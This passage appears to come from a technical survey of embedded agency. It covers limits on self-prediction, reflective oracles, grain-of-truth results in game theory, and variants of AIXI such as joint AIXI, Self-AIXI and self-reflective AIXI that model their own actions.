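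The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error. Wolpert takes the theorem to show that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". For any single quantity, Wolpert's definitions allow some device that infers it, and we construct the question that a given device cannot answer correctly from the device's own answer. The theorem therefore does not prevent an agent from predicting the weather, or most of its own behaviour.

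A second theorem needs no specially constructed question. Two devices cannot both infer each other if they are independent, meaning that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. If they could, someone could set up the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, but no pair of answers satisfies both conditions. Two such agents can each predict many things about the other, but at most one can have a guaranteed method for predicting the other's conclusions.

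Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can force another into any chosen setup and then infer its conclusion. Two devices can never strongly infer each other, even if they are not independent, as *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) also states. Wolpert uses strong inference to build a counterpart of Kolmogorov complexity. For each question about a quantity, it takes the length of the shortest setup needed to answer it, then adds up these lengths. A setup is longer when a smaller share of possible histories contain it. Wolpert argues that this avoids the arbitrary choice of a reference machine, because no universe can contain more than one strong inference device. However, the definition still involves an arbitrary choice, because Wolpert assumes a measure of how much each set of histories counts.

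### Learning about oneself through a boundary

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) ask what a system can find out about its own ability to observe. They assume the system is finite and separable from its environment, meaning the two are not entangled and each has its own state. They also assume the two interact only through a boundary that carries far less information than either side contains.

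A system needs a standard of comparison to get meaning from the bits on its boundary, as a person needs a metre stick to measure length. Fields and colleagues call the physical mechanism that provides this standard a quantum reference frame. They prove that a system cannot use such a frame to determine the frame's size, the number of boundary bits it reads, or its complete input–output behaviour. The system cannot determine these properties for its other frames either, and no component can determine them for another component.

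The proof compares the number of bits a frame reads with the number of its internal parts. A frame that reads $m$ bits needs many more than $m$ parts, so it cannot read enough bits to count them. In the simplest case, the number of parts grows in proportion to $m^2 \log_2 m$, which is 1,024 for 16 bits. But 1,024 takes only 11 bits to write down, and a designer could store it in the system. The argument works only if the system has to discover the number by observing its parts, so this theorem, like Breuer's, limits measurement.

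For classical systems, Fields and colleagues cite an older theorem by Edward Moore that no finite series of input–output tests can determine the function a black box computes. An agent with a perfect quine would know its own program but would still face a limit on computation, because by Rice's theorem no general method can work out a program's input–output behaviour from its code.

Adding a component that monitors the others doesn't help, because the monitor has access to the rest of the system only through its own boundary. Fields and colleagues apply this to neural networks, where each unit receives signals from other units but has no access to the network's architecture or the function the whole network computes. They expect networks that explain their own behaviour to confabulate, as people do.

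In their paper, they accept that systems can model themselves, but they call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory" and hold that systems cannot, in general, test their self-models. This goes further than the theorem, which excludes only complete knowledge gained by observation. For example, an agent can predict that it will need three seconds to sort a list, then time itself with a clock while sorting it. If it needs ten seconds, it has learned that its self-model was wrong.

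## Predictors that can predict themselves

An agent that knows its own program may still be unable to predict what it will do, because the prediction can change the outcome. Any predictor whose surroundings react to its predictions has the same problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam identified the basic obstacle in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning. In modern terms, Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

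### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Take any program that reads the bits so far and outputs a probability for the next one. Run it on the empty sequence and write down the bit with the lower probability, or a 0 if there is a tie. Then run it on the bits written so far, choose the next bit the same way, and repeat forever. A computer can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per step. A program that contains a copy of the predictor can compute every bit in advance and predict the sequence with zero log loss.

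The sequence can be very simple. Laplace's rule, for example, starts with a tie, so the first bit is 0. The rule then assigns a probability of 1/3 to a 1, so the second bit is 1. This produces another tie, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Laplace's rule never does better than guessing on it.

Every computable predictor, however sophisticated, fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor. Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the program for this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions that invert its output. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must therefore be at least about $n$ bits long. Legg also constructs a computable predictor that does this with only slightly more than $n$ bits, but it may take an enormous amount of time to run.

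### Why Solomonoff's predictor is outside its own class

The Solomonoff mixture learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. But its hypothesis class contains everything that a computer can approximate from below, including the probabilities that the mixture itself gives to whole strings. Its predictions for the next bit are ratios of these probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves that a computer cannot approximate these ratios from below.

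Suppose a computer could approximate the mixture's conditional probabilities from below. We write 1s while the computer raises its lower bounds on the probability of another 1. Eventually one of the bounds exceeds 1/2, because a sequence of only 1s is computable and the mixture learns it. At that point we write a 0, then go back to writing 1s until a bound exceeds 1/2 again. The resulting sequence is computable, but the mixture gives a probability below 1/2 to infinitely many of its bits. This is a contradiction, because the mixture learns every computable sequence.

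Whether a predictor can predict itself matters when the world contains it, because events can then depend on its predictions. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes an example that Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed. Every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits depend on the mixture's own predictions. The mixture never fully learns the repetition. At infinitely many even positions, it assigns the correct bit a probability well below 1.

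AIXI is likewise outside its own hypothesis class, so if two AIXI agents meet, neither has a grain of truth, and the theorems about AIXI's learning do not apply to the encounter. A device that solves the halting problem would let both agents compute Solomonoff's predictions, but the problem would recur, because a universal predictor for machines with that device would need a stronger one, and so on.

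Predictors that model each other face a difficulty besides computability. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code. If each simulates the other, the simulations nest without end and neither program finishes. Even if they could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always do better by switching.

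### A device that may toss a coin

Fallenstein and colleagues solve both problems with a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the same oracle.

Let $T$ be a program that can toss coins and query the oracle, and let $x$ be the bits so far. Write $\lambda(1 \mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ halts with output 1 when its input is $x$, and $\lambda(0 \mid x)$ for the probability that it halts with output 0. A query names $T$, $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether the chance of a 1 is above $p$. The oracle is reflective if, for every $T$ and $x$, there is a number $q$ such that

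$$\lambda(1 \mid x) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - \lambda(0 \mid x)$$

and the oracle's answers follow this rule:

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < q \\ 0 & \text{if } p > q \\ \text{any value from 0 to 1} & \text{if } p = q \end{cases}$$

If $T$ always halts and outputs 0 or 1, then $q$ is the probability that it outputs 1. The oracle must answer correctly whenever $q$ is above or below $p$, and may answer at random only when $q = p$. It makes a fresh random choice for every query.

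A program can use a quine to obtain its own source code, query the oracle about whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. If $1 - r$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would never output 1. If $1 - r$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $1 - r$ must be exactly 1/2, which means the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability.

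In other cases, the coin can be biased. If the program asks whether its chance of outputting 1 is above 0.3 and again does the opposite, the same argument shows that this chance is exactly 0.3, so the oracle answers yes 70% of the time.

A program can use the oracle to find any probability to any precision. It checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the range to less than 1/1,000. None of these queries requires running the program it is about, so two programs can predict each other without an endless loop. However, a program can't determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2 with any finite number of queries, which it would need to do to create a new paradox.

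The definition also covers programs that might never halt. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, then $q$ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs. Solomonoff's original mixture assigns such probability to neither output, but under a reflective oracle the probabilities of 0 and 1 always add up to one.

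### Why reflective oracles exist

The definition is circular, because the oracle's answers depend on what programs do, and what programs do depends on the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one oracle satisfies it. They start with two infinite tables. One lists the probability of a yes for every query, and the other lists the probability of a 1 for every program. Any pair of tables can be revised by two rules:

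- The new probability of a yes is 1 if the program's listed chance is above the threshold in the query, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
- The new chance for a program comes from following it for one step. If the step is a coin toss or a query, the new chance is the average of the chances for the states that could come next, weighted by the coin's or the oracle's listed probabilities.

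A reflective oracle corresponds to a pair of tables that is one of its own permitted revisions. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that every pair has at least one permitted revision and that any weighted average of two permitted revisions of the same pair is also permitted. It also requires that if a sequence of pairs converges, and a sequence of their permitted revisions converges too, the limit of the revisions is a permitted revision of the limit of the pairs.

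The liar program shows why the oracle must be free to randomise. Consider a graph with the program's chance of outputting 1 on the horizontal axis and the oracle's chance of answering yes on the vertical axis. The program's behaviour is a line sloping down from the top left corner to the bottom right. The oracle's rule is a step, at 0 on the left half and at 1 on the right. If the oracle had to give a fixed answer at 1/2, the line would pass through a gap in the step. Since the oracle can answer yes with any probability there, a vertical segment fills the gap, and the line crosses the segment at its midpoint.

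This proof does not provide a way to find an oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) does. Its procedure begins with a partial oracle that covers only a few queries and rounds its probabilities coarsely. At each stage it adds a query, refines the rounding, and runs the programs for a limited number of steps to check for violations of the definition. If every extension of the partial oracle violates the definition, the procedure backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, and at least one sequence of extensions never fails, so every part of the oracle eventually stops changing.

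The oracle is therefore limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers, although nobody can tell in general how close the current guess is. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein also prove that reflective oracles cannot be used to solve the halting problem, because randomising removes too much information.

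### A universal predictor inside its own class

In 2015, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used reflective oracles to define versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. The hypotheses are all programs that can query a given reflective oracle, which divides up any lost probability. The predictor is a mixture of these hypotheses and must itself be one of these programs.

The obstacle is again that a prediction is a ratio. If a program can approximate the weights only from below, as with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, then it can approximate both the top and the bottom of the ratio only from below, and this does not determine the ratio. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, avoid the problem with a program that contains its own source code. For the bottom of the ratio, it asks the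 oracle what probability the program itself gives to the history so far. The oracle can supply this number to any precision, so the program only has to approximate the top. Each such query concerns predictions from shorter histories, so the definition is not circular. The resulting predictor, $\xi^O$, gives every string $x$ at least as much probability as the mixture does:

$$\xi^O(x) \;\ge\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x)$$

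The regret bound has the same two-line proof as before, but the hypotheses $\nu$ now include $\xi^O$ and every world that a program could compute from the predictions of $\xi^O$.

We can test this by repeating Putnam's attack. Suppose a world program queries the oracle on whether $\xi^O$ gives the next bit more than an even chance of being 1, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Whenever the prediction is not exactly 1/2, the less likely bit is certain to come up, and $\xi^O$ loses more than one bit. But the world program is one of the hypotheses, so if its description is 100 bits long, the regret bound allows this to happen fewer than 100 times on average. At every other step, $\xi^O$ must predict exactly 1/2 and the oracle chooses the bit at random, so the predictor correctly represents the bit as unpredictable.

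The reflective predictor also learns the rule that Solomonoff's mixture failed to learn. Kusum compares $\xi^O$ with a hypothesis that applies the repetition rule to the even bits and copies the predictions of $\xi^O$ for the odd bits. Their predictions can differ only on the even bits, which the hypothesis always predicts correctly. The total loss of $\xi^O$ on those bits is therefore at most the length of the rule plus a constant, whatever the odd bits are. Solomonoff's original predictor lacks this guarantee because a hypothesis that copies its predictions is not in its hypothesis class. Kusum extends the result to rules that give only a range of probabilities for the next bit.

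A similar argument shows that $\xi^O$ is well calibrated on every sequence, including uncomputable ones. Roughly, if it infinitely often predicts a 1 with probability near 70%, then about 70% of those bits will be 1s in the long run. If the share stayed at 80%, a hypothesis that raised each of those predictions slightly would gain an unlimited advantage over $\xi^O$. The regret bound rules this out because that hypothesis is in the class.

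Reflective AIXI plans with a mixture of the same kind, over environments that can query the oracle. Its rewards are between 0 and 1, and it discounts later ones so that their total weight is finite. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, rewards more than 100 steps away make up less than 0.003% of the total weight, so the agent can estimate an action's value by looking a limited distance ahead. Estimates can never confirm an exact tie between two actions, so the agent leaves the final comparison to the oracle. It tosses a coin whose chance of heads is

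$$\frac{V(a) - V(b) + 1}{2}$$

where $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ are the values of the two actions, and it asks whether this chance is above one half. If the answer is yes, it takes action $a$, and otherwise $b$. The whole agent is then a program that uses the oracle, so an environment can contain it, and another such agent can have it as a hypothesis.

Under this rule, the first player in matching pennies chooses heads if the second player's chance of heads is above 1/2, and the second player chooses heads if the first player's chance is below 1/2. The only consistent solution is for both to choose heads with a chance of 1/2. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who follow the rule are always in a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective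 oracle. Game theorists usually have to specify the players as special objects, but here the players are part of the environment.

### The grain of truth theorems

Those players can ask the oracle about each other's actual programs, but in most situations players have to learn what others will do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability. A set of strategies can satisfy this condition only if it contains each player's best strategy, given that player's beliefs about which strategies in the set the others will use.

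Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players receive 3/4 if they cooperate and 1/4 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other receives 0. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and to defect forever after. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the set of these strategies satisfies the condition. If we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the set. For decades, theorists knew only small sets that satisfied the condition, and several theorems seemed to rule out large ones.

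The strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle form a large set that works. It includes every computable strategy, and it contains a best reply for every reasonable prior over the set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published the construction in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, say that the earlier paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their results cover three situations:

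| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and one another's strategies | Best reply | An exact Nash equilibrium exists, and programs with the oracle can compute it |
| The rules of a repeated game, but not the others' strategies | Best reply to their beliefs | Play becomes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the others' strategies | Thompson sampling | The probability that each player's strategy is approximately a best reply approaches one |

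"Approximate" here means that no player could gain more than some small amount by switching, and the theorems hold however small we make that amount.

Players who do not know the game need the random exploration that Thompson sampling provides, because players who only maximise expected reward may never correct a mistaken belief, as can happen to AIXI with a dogmatic prior. Players who use Thompson sampling do not need to know at the start that other players exist. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so there are limit-computable strategies that achieve this result.

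Wyeth and colleagues also explain why the earlier impossibility theorems do not apply. John Nachbar's theorems assume, roughly, that for every randomised strategy in the set there is a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomised strategy was reasonably likely to take. A strategy that uses the oracle can violate this assumption by doing the opposite of the first program's choice in round one, the opposite of the second program's in round two, and so on.

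Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that small random changes to the payoffs would make exact ties between actions impossible, so rational players of matching pennies would never randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games is countable and so excludes arbitrary changes of this kind. Within that set, the oracle can produce exact ties through how it divides the probability of programs that never halt. The reply is correct, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the oracle, since real payoffs are rarely tied exactly.

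### An oracle for one mixture

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google object to the reflective oracle's freedom to divide up lost probability, because it allows a program that never halts, and so gives no prediction, to count as evidence for a 0 or a 1. Their paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, proposes the reflective universal inductor instead.

This device answers questions only about a universal mixture $\rho$, namely whether the probability $\rho(b \mid x)$ that bit $b$ comes next after $x$ is greater than $p$. The mixture $\rho$ averages over all programs that can query the device, so the definition is again circular, but the paper proves that it has a consistent solution. Programs that stop producing output do not contribute to the predictions, which makes $\rho$ closer to Solomonoff's original mixture. The setup also resembles that of a trained neural network,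 where the agent uses one learned model to predict everything, including other agents that use the same kind of model.

The approach has two limitations. All agents that use the device must share the prior built into $\rho$, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors. Agents can also query the device only a limited number of times per action, so the theory covers agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead but not those that plan over an infinite future. The fault that the approach corrects is minor for prediction because, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, a reflective oracle's arbitrary choices do not stop a mixture from converging to accurate predictions in any computable environment. The inductor is mainly useful for agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts.

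For ordinary reflective oracles, Kusum proves that a single mixture can contain enough information to reconstruct the other hypotheses. The proof modifies $\xi^O$ so that its predictions after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on encode the predictions of every hypothesis in the class. Any sequence starts with at most one of these histories, so the change adds less than 1.6 bits to the total loss.

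### Sharing an oracle

There are many reflective oracles, and they can answer the same query differently. Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is yes. The program's definition doesn't determine the answer, since the oracle can consistently answer yes every time, answer no every time, or toss a fair coin.

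Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each wants to choose the same side of the road as the other. Under one reflective oracle, both keep left. Under another, both keep right, and under a third, each tosses a coin. If the drivers used different oracles, one could keep left and the other right, each sure that the other would do the same. Knowing each other's source code would not prevent the crash, because the definition requires an oracle to be correct only about programs that use that oracle.

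Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle, but suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. This seems plausible for the drivers, since a country's traffic rules resolve ties in the same way for everyone, as a shared oracle does. It is less convincing for strangers or rivals, who have no reason to resolve ties alike. The theorems explain how players can learn one another's strategies, but not how they came to share an oracle.

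The objection is weaker when an agent predicts only itself and a world with no other oracle users. The agent can then use one oracle for both. Wyeth and colleagues expect its predictions to converge even if the real world contains no oracle, provided that the world is among the agent's hypotheses.

### Unlimited computation

No physical agent can have a reflective oracle, because no program can compute one. Limit-computability offers little practical help, because an agent has to act before it knows that the answers have settled. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that no computable approximation to Solomonoff's predictor behaves the same way in the long run. The reflective version faces the same problem, because Putnam's argument applies to any computable substitute.

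Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited resources, but defend the idealisation as a way to find out which of an embedded agent's difficulties come from those limits and which come from being part of the world. The idealisation does separate the two for prediction. An agent with enough computing power can form consistent beliefs about a world that contains itself and equally powerful agents, so self-reference alone does not make this impossible. But when a real agent has to predict a copy of itself before a deadline, the uncertainty comes mostly from computations that neither has finished. A reflective oracle removes that uncertainty by answering in one step, whereas methods such as logical induction are meant to assign probabilities to the possible results of those computations.

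## Treating one's own actions as part of the data

AIXI assigns probabilities only to its percepts and never predicts its own actions. It assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. An agent could instead predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. It could then learn about itself from its own record, and its actions would become evidence about the world.

### What planning leaves out

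Critics of AIXI often cite the anvil problem. Suppose a robot runs a close approximation to AIXI and can drop an anvil on its own computer. All its hypotheses are programs that keep receiving actions after the anvil lands. Some may predict that the camera will go dark and the rewards will stop, but none can predict that the robot will stop choosing actions. If nothing like this has happened to it before, the robot may drop the anvil to find out what it will see next.

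Soares's Heating Up game, with the prize box and the thermometer, makes a similar point about heat. Soares argues that AIXI cannot play it well because AIXI does not regard itself as computed by hardware, and so cannot consider that thinking longer might warm the hardware. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, finds this example weak. If an approximation to AIXI controls which computations its machine runs, it will learn from experience that long computations produce heat. If it has no such control, the game is unfair to it, though it could still learn to predict the heat. The reply seems right about what such an agent can learn, but it assumes that the agent has been in similar situations before, and the box destroys its prizes the first time.

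Wyeth suggests a better version, in which overheating makes the machine carry out actions the agent did not choose. In a simpler case, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave.

Suppose that cleaning a room is worth 10, driving into a wall is worth −30, and staying outside is worth 0. In a radioactive room, half of the robot's commands to clean come out as commands to drive into the wall. On average, a visit is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so the robot should stay outside. AIXI values the visit at 10, because it assumes that once inside it will choose to clean. Its record of earlier visits does not correct this, because the record contains the actions the robot carried out and shows only that driving into walls is bad, which AIXI already took into account. The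 robot therefore keeps going back in, each time planning to clean.

Wyeth and Hutter devised a patch for this, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, the agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each earlier step and uses those intended actions as its history. The history then shows that the robot chose to clean but hit the wall. AIXI can learn this as it would an ordinary fact about the room, such as a slippery floor.

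Orseau and Ring's work on space-time embedded intelligence departs much further from AIXI. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world, so anything that can change the tape can change the agent. This model can easily represent anvils or radiation. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. They study a more direct change to AIXI, applying its universal prior to actions as well as percepts.

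### Joint AIXI

In their model, joint AIXI, the history $h$ is one sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and $\xi$ is Solomonoff's ordinary mixture over such sequences. To predict the percept $e$ that would follow an action $a$, the agent conditions on the action:

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}$$

It then plans ahead as AIXI does, using these predictions.

Unlike in AIXI, an action now changes the weights of the hypotheses. Suppose an agent has two buttons and two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the agent presses the left button 90% of the time, and either button gives a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses the left button 10% of the time, and neither button gives a reward. If the agent conditions on pressing left, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90%, so it expects a reward of 0.9. If it conditions on pressing right, it expects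 0.1. It therefore presses left, although the choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis.

This is how one reasons in evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one had taken them. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, and it ranks the buttons equally. AIXI would also rank them equally, because its hypotheses take actions only as inputs, so an action cannot be evidence for or against a hypothesis.

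Joint AIXI also loses AIXI's guarantees. None of its hypotheses can reproduce the calculation that produces its actions, so the true history may lie outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether the agent would still learn to predict its percepts.

Solomonoff's mixture over actions and percepts can fail to predict the percepts even in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where each action is a 0 or a 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane give a sequence in which each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, and the mixture never fully learns this pattern. If we read the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts, the probability that the mixture gives to the whole series of percepts falls towards zero, so its total log loss grows without limit.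 AIXI's own mixture includes the copying rule among its hypotheses, so its loss never exceeds the length of that rule by more than a constant.

Rescaling the mixture's predictions so that they add up to one fixes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the rescaled mixture learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions the adversary picks, as long as the percepts never stop. Because the rescaled probability of the correct percept approaches one, the original probability of the wrong percept must approach zero. The probability missing from the original predictions must belong to programs that print nothing more, so the agent's error is to keep expecting that there may be no percept at all.

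Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely that a version of this result holds for environments that involve chance, but the question remains open. The result also gives no bound on how long the learning takes.

No one has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make it fail. An agent that always chose 1 in the copying environment would produce an endless string of 1s, which is computable, so the mixture would learn it. Only an uncomputable series of actions can cause the failure. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI's actions form such a series, or whether the agent learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter think these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to define a separate mixture over environments.

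They also describe a compromise that converts each hypothesis about the whole sequence into an environment, then updates the weights on percepts alone. For any actions, this mixture's total loss on percepts exceeds that of AIXI's mixture, or of joint AIXI's, by at most a constant, so it learns the copying environment. It gives some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, but the standard for comparing them is causal, because an action never changes the weights.

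### Planning one step at a time

Joint AIXI predicts percepts from its actions, but when it plans, it still assumes it will control every later action, so it would walk into the radioactive room as AIXI does. To avoid this, an agent has to use its predictions of its own behaviour when it plans.

Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and another over policies it might be following, which it updates on its actions. It chooses only its current action and uses the mixture over policies to predict its later ones. In making that choice, it counts all the rewards it expects to follow, not only the next one.

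Such limited planning might be enough because its effects build up as the agent learns. At first, the agent looks one step ahead and improves on what its self-model predicts. The self-model then learns to predict these improved choices. When the agent looks one step ahead again, it improves on behaviour that already includes one step of planning, so the effect is like planning two steps ahead, and each further round adds another step. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI if its own policy is among its hypotheses about itself and its estimates for actions it does not take are good enough. They did not give an example in which the agent's policy is among its hypotheses, but reflective oracles can provide one.

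Wyeth combines one-step planning with a single mixture $\xi$ over actions and percepts, whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. The resulting agent, self-reflective AIXI, chooses the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\!\left[\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \cdots \,\middle|\, h, a\right]$$

where the numbers $\gamma_t, \gamma_{t+1}, \ldots$ give later rewards less weight. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every remaining step. This one has a single maximum, for the present action, and the expectation averages over later actions as well as later percepts. Because the agent is itself a program that uses the oracle, its hypotheses can include its true history, and the usual convergence theorems apply. There is no longer any need to treat its actions as adversarial.

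The robot can now learn that it often drives into walls in radioactive rooms. Before entering one, it predicts that it will hit a wall about half the time, values the visit at −10 and stays outside. Wyeth gives conditions under which the agent's estimates of its actions' values become accurate. The environment, the agent's policy and the process that corrupts its actions must all be computable with the oracle, and the corruption must always leave every action at least some fixed chance of occurring. This also makes the agent try every action, so the result assumes a good deal of exploration that the agent doesn't have to choose.

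Self-reflective AIXI does not correct every kind of interference. If a fault always swaps two actions, hardened AIXI can learn to select the action it does not prefer, so that the preferred one is carried out. Self-reflective AIXI selects the action it prefers, and the fault replaces it with the other. Wyeth considers this reasonable because a decision theory should tell us which action we want if we have control. It is less satisfactory for an engineer whose robot has its left and right motors crossed, because the agent would not compensate for the fault.

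### Sink or swim

Self-doubt keeps the robot out of the radioactive room, but it can also keep an agent from doing something it would do well. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to drown. Suppose staying put is worth 0.9, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it assumes it will then choose to swim. An agent that plans one step at a time instead uses its self-model to predict what it would do in the water. If the self-model gives swimming a probability of 80%, jumping is worth 0.8, so the agent stays put and never learns that it would have swum.

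Catt and colleagues rule this case out with their assumption about untaken actions, which in Wyeth's view builds in the knowledge that the agent would swim. Wyeth tried to replace this assumption with a more transparent condition, in which the agent starts out nearly certain that it is following its own policy in the true environment. According to the theorem, enough self-trust of this kind makes the agent's behaviour nearly optimal if the environment is deterministic.

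Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions that its policy would not take. In the islands example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is following its own policy, which is to stay. That hypothesis rules out jumping, so the agent's expectations about what would happen if it jumped come entirely from the hypotheses that make up the other 1%. If those predict drowning, the agent stays, as it expected to, and its near-certainty about its own policy does not help. Wyeth thinks a special choice of oracle might repair the proof, but does not believe the theorem is true as stated.

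*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, introduced the reflective universal inductor. It proves that for any fixed number of planning steps, there are a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never comes to act as well as its own beliefs allow, even though its prior has a grain of truth. The proof builds on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors and covers Self-AIXI, so it refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that their assumption holds for all but a few exotic classes of hypotheses.

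Meulemans and colleagues also show that convergence returns if the agent gradually plans further ahead. But this brings back the original problem, because a robot that plans two steps ahead again assumes it will choose to clean once inside the room, and values the visit at 10. No agent described here both jumps into the water and avoids the radiation, since the first requires it to trust its later choices and the second requires it to doubt them.

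### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues call a hypothesis about the whole sequence of actions and percepts a universe. A universe specifies the behavior of both the agent and everything else, so the agent updates its beliefs about universes on its own actions as well as its percepts. If the universes are deterministic, each one already fixes what the agent will do. Conditioning on an action then rules out every universe in which the agent acts differently. The agent picks the action for which the remaining universes are the most rewarding, as if its choice determined which universe it lived in.

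The calculation requires the agent to give every possible history a positive probability, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Otherwise, conditioning on an action it is certain not to take would mean dividing by zero. A single hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to prevent this.

An agent with separate beliefs about its policy and its environment learns nothing about the environment from its own actions. Beliefs about universes can link the two. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs should do so because agents are often alike in ways the researchers call functional similarities. Two AI systems may be copies of the same model, two animals may share genes, and unrelated agents may arrive at the same solution to the same problem.

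A prior based on description length automatically takes similarities between agents' policies into account. Suppose a universe contains two agents and each one's policy takes 200 bits to describe. If the policies are unrelated, describing both takes 400 bits. If they are the same, the description can include the policy once and add a 10-bit pointer to reuse it for the second agent, which takes 210 bits in total. The prior therefore favours the universe with two identical agents over the one with this particular unrelated pair by $2^{190}$ to 1.

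Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the prior weight of a universe $\lambda$ with the weights of its policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$ taken separately:

$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} \approx K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda) + \text{constant}$$

In the example, if we ignore everything in the environment except the other agent, this is 200 + 200 − 210 = 190 bits, plus the constant. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior $S$ can be as large as we like, whichever reference machine we choose. The proof builds a policy and an environment around the same long program, so describing them together saves nearly the whole length of that program.

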